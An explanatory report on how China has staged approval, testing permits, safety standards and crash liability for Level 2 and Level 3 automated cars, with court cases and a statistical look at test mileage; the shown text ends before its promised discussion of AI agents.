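# How China staged approval and liability for conditional driving automation, and what that suggests for AI agents

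## Levels of driving automation and the bodies that approve cars in China

Conditional driving automation lets a car drive itself on certain roads and in certain conditions, while a person on board stays ready to take over. China approved its first two such models for road use in December 2025. *China Launches L3 Automated Driving, But Legal and Safety Risks Persist* (Luo and Dong, 2025) describes the approval as the technology's official launch in the country.

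In slow traffic on a city motorway, the system in such a car keeps it in its lane, brakes when the queue stops and moves off when the queue does. The person in the driver's seat is reading messages instead of driving. If the motorway ends, heavy rain sets in or a sensor fails, the system signals for that person to take the wheel, and they may have to do so within seconds.

### The levels

China's terms for the levels of driving automation come from GB/T 40429-2021, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021). Its drafters worked from J3016, the scheme from the American engineering body SAE International. They added requirements on monitoring whether the driver can take over and on reducing risk, according to SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. Before the standard took effect, many carmakers sold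 assistance systems under labels such as "L2.5", "quasi-L3" and "L2.9", according to CnEVPost's *China's definition of driving automation levels comes into effect* (2022).

The standard sorts driving functions by who does which part of the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of perceiving the road, deciding, steering, accelerating and braking. The task does not include choosing a destination and a route.

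At Level 2, which Chinese rules call combined driver assistance, the system steers, controls speed, and detects some of what happens on the road. The human is still the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a guide to the SAE terms, gives this test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". A Level 2 driver must watch the road throughout and correct the system when necessary.

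At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic that its engineers designed it for. The Chinese standard also has a wider term, the operational design condition, which includes the state of the vehicle and the people in it. An occupant who falls asleep can therefore put the car outside its design limits even if the road and weather haven't changed.

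The standard calls the person reading messages in the queue a fallback-ready user, a role distinct from driver and passenger. An annex to the approval draft of January 2020, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *汽车驾驶自动化分级* (2020), lists the user's duties. The user may look away from the road but has to stay alert enough to react to something like an ambulance siren. The user must take over in response to a takeover request or when some other part of the car fails.

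A takeover request is the system's signal that the human must resume driving. Under the 2020 draft, the system must send one when the car is about to leave its operating conditions, when the system itself fails, or when the user's ability to take over is about to become inadequate. It must then keep driving for "a certain time" so that the user can respond. The draft doesn't specify how many seconds, which matters because, according to Luo and Dong, a relaxed person needs five to ten seconds to regain full control, while current Level 3 systems give only a few seconds' warning. Some requests are predictable. A recommended standard for automated systems, *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), uses the term "planned takeover event" for these and gives the example of a car reaching the edge of its operational design domain. The end of the motorway would count, but a sudden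 sensor failure would not.

A minimal-risk manoeuvre is an action, such as stopping, that the system takes by itself to reach a safe state when nobody takes over. In GB/T 40429-2021, this ability is the defining feature of Level 4, high automation. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its operating conditions and performs the manoeuvre if the user ignores a takeover request. There is no fallback-ready user at this level, and some Level 4 vehicles, such as park shuttle buses, have no manual controls. A Level 4 system may also delay giving up control if doing so abruptly would be dangerous, whereas the 2020 draft had a Level 3 system release control as soon as the user asked.

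If the user of a Level 3 car failed to respond, the 2020 draft required only a risk-reducing measure, such as stopping in the lane. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes stricter draft rules from February 2026, under which the car would have to carry out a "minimal risk strategy", which can include moving out of the way of traffic before it stops. This would bring Level 3 close to Level 4 on this point, and the remaining difference is that a Level 3 design still relies on a human.

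The annexes to the 2020 draft give the whole division of labour:

| Level | Name in the standard | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback at the system's limits | Operating conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Emergency assistance | Driver | Driver and system | Driver | Limited |
| 1 | Partial driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver and system | Driver | Limited |
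| 2 | Combined driver assistance | System | Driver and system | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditionally automated driving | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who then becomes the driver | Limited |
| 4 | Highly automated driving | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Fully automated driving | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Automation levels apply to individual driving functions, not to whole cars. The same car may offer a Level 3 function on motorways and a Level 2 function on city streets, so whether the human or the system was driving at a given moment depends on which function was active.

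### The permissions a car needs

In China, a car that meets the definition of Level 3 still needs several permissions from different bodies before anyone may use it on the road.

Product access, China's counterpart to type approval, is permission to make and sell a vehicle model. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) grants it under the *道路机动车辆生产企业及产品准入管理办法*, its measures on access for vehicle makers and their products. A carmaker must first gain access as a firm. It must have the premises, money, staff and design ability for the work, and it must be able to keep its production consistent and service what it sells. Only then can it apply for access for a particular model. Under Article 16, reproduced in Weixin's *Policy and regulatory basis*, a firm may make and sell a vehicle only after it has obtained access, and it must keep meeting the conditions afterwards. In January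 2026 MIIT added reliability tests for new vehicles to curb the safety risks of hurried development, according to Caixin's *China Sets Stricter Entry Rules to Rein In Rushed Car Launches* (2026).

The State Administration for Market Regulation, the market regulator, is also involved at this stage. It approves national standards together with the Standardization Administration, and it oversees recalls. The certification administration (CNCA), which works under it, sets the rules for the compulsory "CCC" certificate that designated bodies issue for cars, most recently revised in *认监委关于发布汽车强制性产品认证实施规则的公告* (2020). A draft notice from the market regulator and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, *关于进一步加强智能网联汽车准入、召回及软件在线升级管理的通知*, covers both access and recall. It would add the technical parameters of driver assistance and online software updates to the file that the ministry reviews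 for access, because a maker can change how a car drives after the ministry has approved it and a customer has bought it.

The police, under the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), register each individual vehicle and issue its number plate. A company that carries passengers or goods for money also needs a transport licence from the transport authorities, which are headed by the Ministry of Transport. Cities divide the work in the same way. Shanghai's consultation draft on testing and demonstration, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, assigns product access to the industry commission, road transport to the transport commission and plates to the police. Shanghai issued the final measures in October 2026, and according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an annotated register of the Chinese rules, they set prerequisites for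 commercial services in all three areas. So a private buyer of the car in the motorway queue needs an approved model and a registered vehicle, while a robotaxi company also needs a transport licence.

Cars that are not ready for unrestricted sale can receive narrower permissions. A testing permit is local permission to run trials of a particular vehicle on named roads, and it does not approve the model for sale. The Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's draft rules, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026), are typical in that tests take place on designated stretches of road and the police issue temporary plates.

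Conditional access goes further than a testing permit because it approves the model, though only for named roads, speeds and users, and with monitoring attached. The industry, police, transport and housing ministries opened this route in November 2023. *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2023), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, stresses that a Level 3 or Level 4 model that is ready for mass production must gain access before cars of that model may go onto roads in a limited area.

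### The ranks of Chinese rules

These permissions rest on rules of different rank, and a lower rule has to conform to the higher ones. Below the constitution are national laws, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes. State Council regulations come next. Below those are ministry rules, such as the access measures, and local ordinances, which local people's congresses or their standing committees pass for their own territory, as Beijing and Shenzhen have done for automated cars. The *道路机动车辆生产准入许可管理条例*, a consultation draft from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, would move vehicle access up into a State Council regulation. Much of what governs automated cars ranks below all of these, in notices, guidelines and trial measures. According to the *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* register, such documents generally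 may not create a new licence or penalty. A ministry that wants to admit a new kind of car by notice therefore has to use an existing permission, as the 2023 pilot did with product access.

Technical standards form a separate system. Nobody may produce, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory standard, marked GB. A recommended standard, marked GB/T, is voluntary but can become binding if a law, permit or contract requires it. The taxonomy of levels is a recommended standard. The safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems is mandatory and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

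A car's automation level does not determine who is liable for a crash, so the maker of a Level 3 system is not automatically liable just because the system was driving. A standard describes a product, and a product that fails a mandatory standard is kept off the market. Chinese courts use the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law to decide who must compensate an injured person, and the Supreme People's Court confirmed in September 2026 that this holds for automated cars too. However, *China's Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, by the Fangda lawyers Zhang, Zhu and Xu, points out that the existing traffic law assumes a human driver. Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* notes that the 2021 standard put vehicles into categories without dealing with automated driving in law.

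In Shenzhen, the party driving the car and the party that pays for a crash can be different. According to CnEVPost, the national taxonomy treats the system as the "driving subject" while a Level 3 function is active. Yet under Shenzhen's ordinance, if a car with a driver on board is at fault in a crash, the driver pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the producer if a defect caused the crash. The ordinance doesn't contradict the taxonomy, which describes only who performs the driving task.

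SESEC reported in 2020 that the engineers' taxonomy could support later laws on automated driving. The draft traffic law, which had its first reading in August 2026, uses the taxonomy's categories to define an automated vehicle as one that performs the entire dynamic driving task in place of the driver within its design conditions. If the draft passes, the statute rather than the standard will determine who is responsible, and a later statute could allocate responsibility differently without changing the standard.

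A car can therefore be allowed on the road before there is a mandatory safety standard for its kind, and it can meet such a standard before any national law determines who is responsible for its driving. Separate rules cover the record of what the system did. In what order did China settle permission, safety requirements, records and responsibility? Can we infer anything from that order about how it will treat AI agents, the systems that make payments, change files or take other actions towards a goal with limited human direction?

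## Where assisted driving ends and automated driving begins

The boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 determines whether the person behind the wheel has a driver's duties under traffic law. A passenger might not notice the difference, because cars at both levels can handle a motorway queue.

Most new cars in China have Level 2 assisted driving. Industry ministry official Guo Shougang said in September 2026 that over 70% of new passenger cars in the first half of the year had combined driver assistance (Cui, 2026, *稳妥推进智能网联汽车生产准入和上路通行试点*). More than 30% had Navigate on Autopilot (NOA) (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*). NOA is a more capable form of Level 2 that keeps speed, changes lanes and takes motorway ramps. The first Level 3 cars run only in designated areas (Xinhua, 2026, *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road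 safety law*).

### The definitions in Article 95

The *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)* would put the boundary between assisted and automated driving into a national statute for the first time. Article 95 defines an automated-driving vehicle as one that, under its design operating conditions, "continuously and automatically performs all dynamic driving tasks on behalf of the driver". The Chinese verb translated here as "on behalf of", 代替, is closer to "replace". A driver-assistance function, under its own design operating conditions, helps the driver with part of those tasks.

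Article 95 doesn't mention levels of automation, so a Level 3 car and a Level 5 car both fit the first definition. When legislators reviewed the draft on 28 August 2026, Wang Tiemin, a member of the Standing Committee, proposed dividing responsibility by level, according to China News Service's *中国拟为自动驾驶划出"法治跑道"* (2026).

The article then adds that a car on the road with its automated function off comes under the same rules as an ordinary car, as does a car that has only driver assistance. Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions, told Sixth Tone that the draft's rules depend on whether the function was active at the time, not just on whether the car has one.

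Suppose the Level 3 car in the motorway queue reaches its exit. The person in the seat takes the wheel, drives down the ramp and switches on the car's Level 2 function for the city streets. The car is steering itself again, but its automated function is off, so this person is now a driver and has to watch the road. Reading messages is now unsafe and can lead to a penalty. According to *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (Liu, 2026), the draft sets a fine of 200 to 500 yuan and allows a three-month licence suspension for a driver who causes a crash or other serious consequences while using a handheld phone or watching videos.

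Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Liu that the law needs two sets of rules because it makes little sense to look for a driver's fault when the system was driving. The draft therefore holds the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the automated function is active, but the human driver remains responsible for violations under Level 2.

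### The Tongling crash

The best-known Chinese crash involving assisted driving happened on 29 March 2025. At about 10.44 p.m., an SU7, an electric saloon made by the technology company Xiaomi, hit a concrete divider on an expressway in Tongling, Anhui province. Three university students died. Xiaomi said in a statement that the car had been travelling at 116 km/h with NOA on. Caixin's *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi's EV Ambitions* (2025) reported the statement and also that Xiaomi had given its driving and system data to the police.

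Xiaomi also released part of the log. Fortune (2025) reported that the assistance function had been on for less than 20 minutes and that the car had issued alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel. According to Carscoops, the system warned of an obstacle ahead and began to brake at 10:44:24, and one second later the driver took control, steered left by about 22 degrees and applied 31% braking. After another second, the braking was at 38% and the driver had steered slightly back to the right. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that the car crashed about three seconds after the driver took over, while still doing 97 km/h. Xiaomi said there were roadworks on that stretch.

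A car at 116 km/h covers about 32 metres per second, so the driver had roughly 100 metres between the warning and the divider. The whole sequence took about four seconds. Luo and Dong estimate that a relaxed person needs five to ten seconds to regain full control.

The legal meaning of this log depends almost entirely on the system's automation level. NOA is Level 2, so the driver was driving for the whole 20 minutes, and the steering wheel alerts are evidence that the driver wasn't paying attention. If the car had been running an approved Level 3 function, the person would have been entitled to look away, and the same log would be evidence that the system noticed the roadworks far too late and left the person too little time to respond.

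The log comes from Xiaomi, which has an interest in what people conclude from it. Shen reports that Tongling's authorities set up a special investigation team, but no official finding on the cause seems to have followed, so the public account still rests largely on Xiaomi's data. Findings on another fatal SU7 crash, in October 2025, shouldn't be applied to this one. Caixin's *Fatal Xiaomi EV Crash Raises Questions Over Door Handle Safety* (2026) reports that a battery short circuit in that crash cut the power to the doors and the driver burned to death.

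### Limits on marketing and the Level 2 standard

Regulators had already started on two of the later rules before the Tongling crash. On 25 February 2025, a month before the crash, the industry ministry and the market regulator issued the final version of their notice on product access, recall and over-the-air software updates, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*.

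The guide attached to the notice, *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南* (2025), applies to Level 2 as the national taxonomy defines it. Makers must describe the system's level, abilities and limits truthfully and in full. They may not name or advertise a Level 2 function in a way that suggests to customers that they can use it as an automated driving system. Under the guide, makers should also manage the safety of their software updates, monitor safety incidents, and investigate and report accidents.

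After the crash, the two bodies turned to how cars should respond to inattentive drivers. Their draft notice of August 2025, *关于加强智能网联新能源汽车产品召回、生产一致性监督管理与规范宣传的通知*, would require makers to monitor closely for drivers who let go of the wheel or fall asleep. The car would then have to respond promptly, for example by sounding a warning, vibrating the wheel, limiting its speed, pulling over or disabling the assistance function. Neither the user nor the car's software could turn the monitoring off. The market regulator could treat inadequate monitoring as a possible defect, which can lead to a recall. The draft also draws on existing laws on advertising and unfair competition. Consultation closed on 15 September 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Notice on strengthening recall, production consistency supervision, and standardised publicity* (2025) lists no final version.

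The mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, has firmer legal force and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The ministry began work on it in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026), building on earlier recommended standards for driving in one lane and across several. It sets separate requirements for three kinds of product:

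- basic single-lane systems
- basic multi-lane systems
- navigation-assisted systems such as NOA

For all three, the standard covers how the system performs, what data it records and what the manufacturer must do to assure safety. It also sets requirements for human-machine interaction (how the car informs its driver and keeps them involved), instruction manuals and user training. Li connects these last requirements to the system's purpose of assisting the driver. The safety of a Level 2 car depends on both the system and the driver, so a standard for the system alone would miss the risks that come from the driver. Testers will try the system on a track and on public roads, and check the manufacturer's documents.

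Article 102 of the draft traffic law would put similar duties into statute for automated driving. Makers and importers of automated cars, or firms acting for them, would have to train owners in the automated function and supply manuals and videos on driving and emergencies. They would also have to state the function's operating conditions truthfully and keep their advertising consistent with them.

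Sixth Tone links the draft to disputes in which critics accused carmakers of using *zhineng jiashi*, "intelligent driving", as if it meant automated driving. But Article 102 refers to makers of automated-driving vehicles, and a company that sells only Level 2 cars isn't clearly one of them. Unless legislators widen the wording, the February 2025 notice and general advertising law will probably remain the main tools against a maker that oversells driver assistance.

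### Drivers who left the driving to the system

Chinese courts have already had to decide whether a person who leaves all the driving to a Level 2 system is still the driver. In the leading case, a man named Wang, in Zhejiang province, had been drinking. He fitted a device that imitated a hand on the steering wheel, set the car to drive, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep, according to The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026). The car stopped near its destination and blocked the road, where passers-by found him. The court convicted Wang of dangerous driving and sentenced him to one month and 15 days of criminal detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan, LINE TODAY reports.

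On 13 February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published this as Guiding Case 271. Wei's *辅助驾驶,车主不能免责!* (2026), in the *People's Daily*, sets out the court's rule that an assistance system can't replace the human driver, and a person who switches it on is still the one actually performing the driving task. If that person also uses an unauthorised accessory to evade the car's monitoring, they remain the driver even outside the driver's seat. The court meant this as a single national standard, according to Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026). China has no general doctrine of binding precedent, but courts should refer to guiding cases when the facts are similar, and a former judge, Guo Feng, has called such cases "de facto binding", as Supreme People's Court Monitor notes.

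The first case was easier because Wang had cheated the monitoring system. In a separate case in Wuhan, another man named Wang used a Level 2 system without cheating the monitoring system. At about 2 a.m. on 18 October 2025, he entered a destination, capped the speed at 40 to 50 km/h and let the car drive him home. Five minutes later it stopped correctly at a red light and stayed there, with Wang asleep inside and more than 212 mg of alcohol per 100 ml of blood. The main dispute in court was whether he was still legally the driver. The court decided that he was, because a Level 2 system can't ensure safety by itself in every situation. He received a month and a half of detention and a 3,000-yuan fine, according to Huanqiu's *男子酒后开"智驾"回家醉倒红绿灯前* (2026).

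Duan, a drunk driver from Jiangsu, came close to testing whether a system that drives for an hour without help can still be mere assistance. He turned on his car's driving assistance on the motorway and fell asleep. The car drove for more than 100 kilometres, or about an hour at motorway speeds, then stopped in a live lane. A rear-end collision involving two vehicles followed, and several people were injured. The court convicted Duan of dangerous driving and ordered him to pay compensation (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

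The hour of competent driving did not change who the driver was, and the way the drive ended suggests why it shouldn't have. A long, trouble-free stretch of motorway doesn't test whether a system can prompt a human to take over in time, as a Level 3 system must.

In another case, a driver named Qiu fell asleep drunk on a downhill section of expressway near Shaoxing, and his Level 2 system stopped the car by itself when it detected no response, according to a second report by Internet Info Agency (2026). The stop resembles the minimal-risk manoeuvre of a Level 4 system, but Qiu still faced a dangerous driving charge. One good stop doesn't make a Level 2 system Level 4, but it shows that a system can have abilities above its level.

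These were all prosecutions for drink-driving at Level 2. They settle who the driver was, but give little guidance on how a driver and a maker should share the cost of a crash if the system was also defective. They also don't cover a drunk person in a Level 3 car. Under the taxonomy, a fallback-ready user is expected to be fit to take over, but the draft law's chapter on automated cars sets no rule on that person's sobriety while the function is active.

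### A Level 3 car outside its operating conditions

If heavy rain is outside a Level 3 system's operating conditions, Article 96 of the draft traffic law requires the maker to ensure that nobody can activate the function in heavy rain. When this safeguard works, the function stays off, the car counts as an ordinary car and the human drives.

The case is harder when the lock fails and the function activates outside its design operating conditions. Article 95 describes an automated car as one that does all the driving *under its design operating conditions*, so the maker might argue that the car wasn't automated at that point and the person in the seat was the driver. The rest of the chapter supports the opposite reading, because the ordinary rules apply when the function is not activated, and here it was. The maker had also failed in its duty to prevent activation. It would have a better argument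 if the owner had tampered with the lock, because Article 96 forbids anyone to alter the function without authorisation.

Rain that starts mid-journey is a different case, because the function was on lawfully when the conditions changed. The system must then ask the human to take over, but Zheng Fei told Sixth Tone that the draft leaves liability during the handover unresolved.

### The maker's declaration

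The maker chooses a function's level when it designs the car and writes the manual. Two cars could therefore behave identically on the same motorway while their occupants have opposite legal positions, because one maker declared Level 2 and the other obtained approval for Level 3. The objection is that the boundary depends more on the label than on how the car drives. It also gives makers a reason to build very capable systems and keep calling them assistance. China News Service says some carmakers sold assistance as self-driving and then, after a crash, blamed the user for not taking over in time.

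A regulator can enforce a declared level of automation, whereas capability changes with the road, the weather and the latest software update, and a police officer can't measure it at the roadside. The declared level is fixed before the journey. The ministry can check the design against it during product access, the market regulator can compare it with the advertising, and the owner can know in advance whether looking away is allowed. Under the draft, a car declared as Level 3 must also pass a test of compliance with traffic rules before it gains access.

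The reply is convincing on overclaiming. A driver needs a clear answer before setting off, and a test of actual capability would provide one only after a crash, once experts had argued about it. But the rules do much less about underclaiming. Nothing in the draft's chapter on automated cars requires a maker to seek Level 3 approval for a system that could meet the requirements, and as long as the maker sells it honestly as Level 2, the customer remains the driver. GB 47955-2026 reduces this problem by setting minimum safety requirements for assistance systems, but it doesn't move the boundary between assisted and automated driving.

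Carmakers could also manipulate the boundary during a journey. Zheng Fei warned that they can deactivate an automated system, and could tamper with it after an accident to avoid liability. If the system switched off a second before impact, the carmaker could claim that a human had been driving an ordinary car.

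## Testing zones and local permits

Companies tested automated cars on Chinese roads, under permits from local authorities, for years before any carmaker could sell a Level 3 model.

### What a testing permit allows

To get a permit under draft rules from the Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, a company first signs a "safety self-declaration" that names the car, its test driver, the roads, the dates and the functions on trial. Once a joint body of the city's industry, transport and police authorities confirms the declaration, the company takes it to the traffic police, who issue a temporary number plate. The trial normally lasts no longer than 18 months. The automated function may run only on the roads in the declaration, so someone has to drive the car by hand from the depot to the test route.

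Unlike product access, a local testing permit doesn't let the maker sell the car. Xiamen even excludes cars that have ever had a normal registration, so a customer's car can't be a test car.

Shenzhen's registration measures of March 2026 accept Level 3 and Level 4 models from the city's own product catalogue as well as the national one, according to the *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* register. These cars must be used within Shenzhen. The arrangement is closer to local product access than to a testing permit, because the approval covers a model and leads to registration.

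### The steps from track to paying passengers

The industry, police and transport ministries issued national testing rules in 2018 and replaced them in 2021 with rules that also cover demonstrations, in which a car carries people or goods. Local governments fill in the details. Nearly 30 provincial-level governments had issued their own rules by 2021, Xinhua Silk Road reported.

The 2021 rules may have been replaced. A Xinhua dispatch of 25 November 2026, carried by 焦作网 as *国内智能网联汽车道路测试管理细则更新 加快 L3 级自动驾驶试点落地*, reports that the ministries have issued a new version with simpler approvals and more detailed duties on remote monitoring, data retention and accidents. The local rules described here predate that version.

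A car begins on a closed track with physical barriers around it. Under Xiamen's draft, an accredited centre tests the automated functions there, and the car must complete at least 200 km of reliability driving. If a company seeks permits for several cars, each needs a report showing that it matches the others, and the centre tests a random sample of at least 10% of them. Under Shanghai's consultation draft, a Level 3 car must cope with situations including pedestrians crossing the road, vehicles cutting in and objects that the system can detect but can't identify. The car must also recognise a police officer directing traffic, or at least prompt the human to take over.

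To move testing onto public roads, a company in Xiamen needs the test centre's report, a test plan that an outside body has reviewed, and at least 5 million yuan of accident cover for each car. It must also be able to monitor the car remotely. The test driver needs three years' driving experience, no record of drink-driving and at least 50 hours of the company's training. Only trained test staff may ride along, and the car carries weights instead of cargo. The driver has to watch the car and the road throughout, even if the system is designed for Level 4, and so in practice has the duties of a Level 2 driver.

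Before moving on to the demonstration stage, each car must have driven itself for 240 hours or 1,000 km on the roads where the company wants to carry people or goods, without a traffic violation or a crash for which it was responsible. The register lists the same figures for Jiangmen, another southern city. A car can qualify in far less than 240 hours. At an average of 25 km/h it covers 1,000 km in 40 hours, and the 240-hour option helps only a vehicle that averages less than about 4 km/h. A week or so of clean driving can show that a car doesn't make gross errors on a given route, but it's too little to show how often the car will make rare, serious ones.

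Passengers at this stage are volunteers, and Shanghai's draft requires them to understand the risks and sign an agreement. Before a company moves up a stage there, a technical body uses data uploaded from the company's cars to assess which situations the cars have met, how safely they drove on roads with different levels of risk, and how reliable the system was.

The company may then charge for rides or deliveries. Cities call this stage "demonstration operation" or a "commercial pilot", and it is still a trial. Nanjing's draft rules, *南京市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用与商业化试点管理实施细则（试行）*, distinguish it from commercial operation, which is for vehicles that have completed testing and meet the transport industry's requirements. Xiamen limits paid trips to roads where the car has already completed its unpaid demonstration.

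Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, requires much more experience. According to the register, a company needs 30,000 km of earlier demonstrations or paid pilots anywhere in China, or 10,000 km of automated demonstration in Pingshan. Each car in the paid service must also have completed 240 hours or 1,000 km of automated demonstration on the proposed routes or in the proposed area.

Taking the human out of the driver's seat adds a second set of steps. Wuxi's rules, *无锡市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则*, divide road testing, demonstration and paid demonstration into versions with and without a driver, and companies have to work through them in order. Pingshan puts numbers on this:

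- Before the first test with an empty driver's seat, a vehicle configuration needs 15,000 km of road testing in the district. Up to five matching cars may pool their distance.
- Before the first driverless demonstration, the company needs 8,000 km of driverless road testing.
- Before a driverless car joins a paid pilot, that car needs 240 hours or 1,000 km of driverless demonstration.

The pooling rule treats five cars with the same hardware and software as one system for safety purposes, which is reasonable as long as the software stays the same.

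In Shanghai, a company can charge fares under a local permit for years and still need product access before its service stops being a trial.

### Shanghai's measures of October 2026

Shanghai's current measures run until 29 October 2031. They cover Level 3 and Level 4 cars, and tests of Level 2 systems on motorways and urban expressways. The register summarises them article by article.

A driverless car being tested needs a remote safety officer, a person who monitors it over a network and can intervene. The default is one officer per car, but a company may apply for a ratio as low as one officer for every three cars. Jiangmen allows that ratio from the start.

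If a driverless car fails or leaves its operating conditions, it must immediately carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre while the remote officer helps. If it still can't move, the company must dispatch staff within 15 minutes of the failure. The limit applies only to when staff leave, so they can arrive later and still comply. This is still much stricter than the consultation draft, which allowed two hours.

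Four kinds of event oblige the company to suspend the activity at once:

- a crash that sets off an airbag
- a crash that sets off certain other single-use restraints, or devices that protect pedestrians and cyclists
- an injury or death
- a major social impact

The company must report to the city's joint working group within 24 hours and send an analysis within five days. Shanghai's draft list had no exception for crashes that were someone else's fault, while Xiamen's draft ends a car's trial after a serious crash unless the car bore no responsibility. Shanghai's approach makes sense for a first response, since nobody knows in the first hour who was at fault. Its draft told the company to stop "relevant activities", which could mean one car or the whole fleet.

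A company also needs approval from the city's working group before it makes a significant change to the software or operating conditions. During road tests and unpaid demonstrations, it can use a lighter procedure for updates that leave the software's architecture, functions and operating conditions essentially unchanged. Once the company charges passengers, updates need review in advance.

Chongqing set different thresholds for motorway testing in May 2026, when its industry commission, police and transport commission issued *重庆市智能网联汽车高速公路测试管理细则（试行）*. A batch of Level 3 cars needs a combined 2,000 km of safe driving before it may test on a motorway, while each Level 4 car needs 10,000 km of its own, the local broadcaster reported in *重庆智能网联汽车高速公路测试新规实施* (2026). Ten Level 3 cars could qualify with 200 km each, a fiftieth of what each Level 4 car must drive. The Level 3 requirement is presumably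 lower because a human is ready to take over. Level 4 cars then test on the motorway in three stages, first with escort cars in front and behind, then with one behind, and finally alone.

These differences burden companies that work in several cities. *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* (Lu, 2026) reports that Sun Yin, who chairs a state-backed developer in Shanghai's Changning district, called for "one-stop services for approvals and oversight". Some cities have begun to accept each other's results. Shanghai's draft would let the working group cut tests and paperwork for a company that has already qualified elsewhere.

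### The scale of testing by October 2026

Guo Shougang of the industry ministry gave the national totals on 22 October 2026, according to 经济参考报's *L3准入试点扩容 多要素推动自动驾驶商业化落地* (2026). China had 17 national testing and demonstration zones and 20 pilot cities for "vehicle-road-cloud integration", in which cars exchange data with roadside equipment and remote computers. Authorities had issued more than 20,000 testing permits and opened 57,000 km of road. Test vehicles had covered more than 220 million km.

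The network of designated roads has grown about twentyfold from just over 2,800 km in 2021. Shanghai alone had opened 5,238.82 km of these roads by the end of 2025, covering about a third of the city's area, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026).

At the same conference, a vice-minister of industry gave the 57,000 km figure, while a vice-minister of transport said that over 30,000 km of automated-driving test roads were in use. CCTV News's *工信部：智能网联汽车迈入规模化应用新阶段* (2026) reports both figures without explaining the difference. The industry ministry may be counting every road that a city has opened, while the transport ministry may be counting only those that companies use.

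An even split of 220 million km would give each permit about 11,000 km. The real distribution is probably very uneven, because a robotaxi that runs all day covers far more distance than a prototype that a carmaker tests occasionally.

### What 220 million kilometres can prove

Even a distance this large may not show that the vehicles are safe. If nobody had died over that distance, how high could the true death rate still be?

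If deaths happen independently and at a constant average rate *r* per kilometre, the probability of none in *D* kilometres is e^(−rD). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability is 5%. Setting e^(−rD) = 0.05 gives *r* ≈ 3/*D*. For 220 million km, the bound is about 1.4 deaths per 100 million km. A higher rate would make a record without deaths unlikely, but the record can't rule out lower rates.

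The bound of 1.4 deaths per 100 million km depends heavily on the assumption that there were no deaths. One death would raise it to about 2.2, and two to about 2.9. 经济参考报 reports the permits, roads and distance but not the number of crashes or deaths, so 1.4 is a hypothetical bound and can't be treated as a finding about Chinese automated cars.

Even if a record without deaths were confirmed, no single company could claim the bound for its own system, because the 220 million km were driven by many systems and the pooled figure can conceal a dangerous one. If one system drove 20 million km with a true rate of 5 deaths per 100 million km, and all the others were perfectly safe, the expected number of deaths would be one, and there would be a 37% chance of seeing none. The pooled bound would then be 1.4 deaths per 100 million km, less than a third of that system's true rate.

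A company has to rely on the distance its own system has driven, which usually isn't enough. If the system has driven 10 million km without a death, the upper bound on its death rate is 30 per 100 million km. To show a rate below 1 per 100 million km with the same confidence, it would need to drive 300 million km without a death, which is more than the distance reported for the entire country.

Software updates further reduce the test distance that can be used as evidence. A new version may be safer than the last, but it may also fail in new ways, so the old version's kilometres are evidence about the new one only if the two behave alike. Shanghai reviews significant updates for the same reason.

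Much of the driving also took place with a human ready to correct mistakes. If a safety driver brakes in time, the kilometre counts as crash-free, even though the system alone might have hit someone. These distances therefore reflect how the system and driver perform together, and are little guide to how the same car would perform without a driver unless the company also counts the interventions and works out what would have happened without them. The national total doesn't separate driverless distance from the rest or show how much of the driving was on easy roads.

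Testing still produces useful evidence. Minor crashes, emergency braking and takeovers are much more common than deaths, so a regulator can learn from them over shorter distances. Shanghai's draft requires companies to upload raw data on takeover requests, serious system failures, collisions and near misses. An engineer could use these data to compare two software versions long before either had driven far enough to reveal its death rate.

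### Robotaxi failures and the question of a pause

The best-known failures of 2025 and 2026 involved Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. In August 2025, one of its cars drove into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board. In spring 2026, many of its cars stopped on roads across Wuhan at about the same time, some with passengers inside. News reports described this as a system failure.

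The two incidents call for different safeguards. A car that fails to avoid a pit has a perception or route-planning problem, which more tests on roads with construction work might expose. The Wuhan stoppages were a failure of a whole fleet, which testing cars one by one on a track would be unlikely to reveal.

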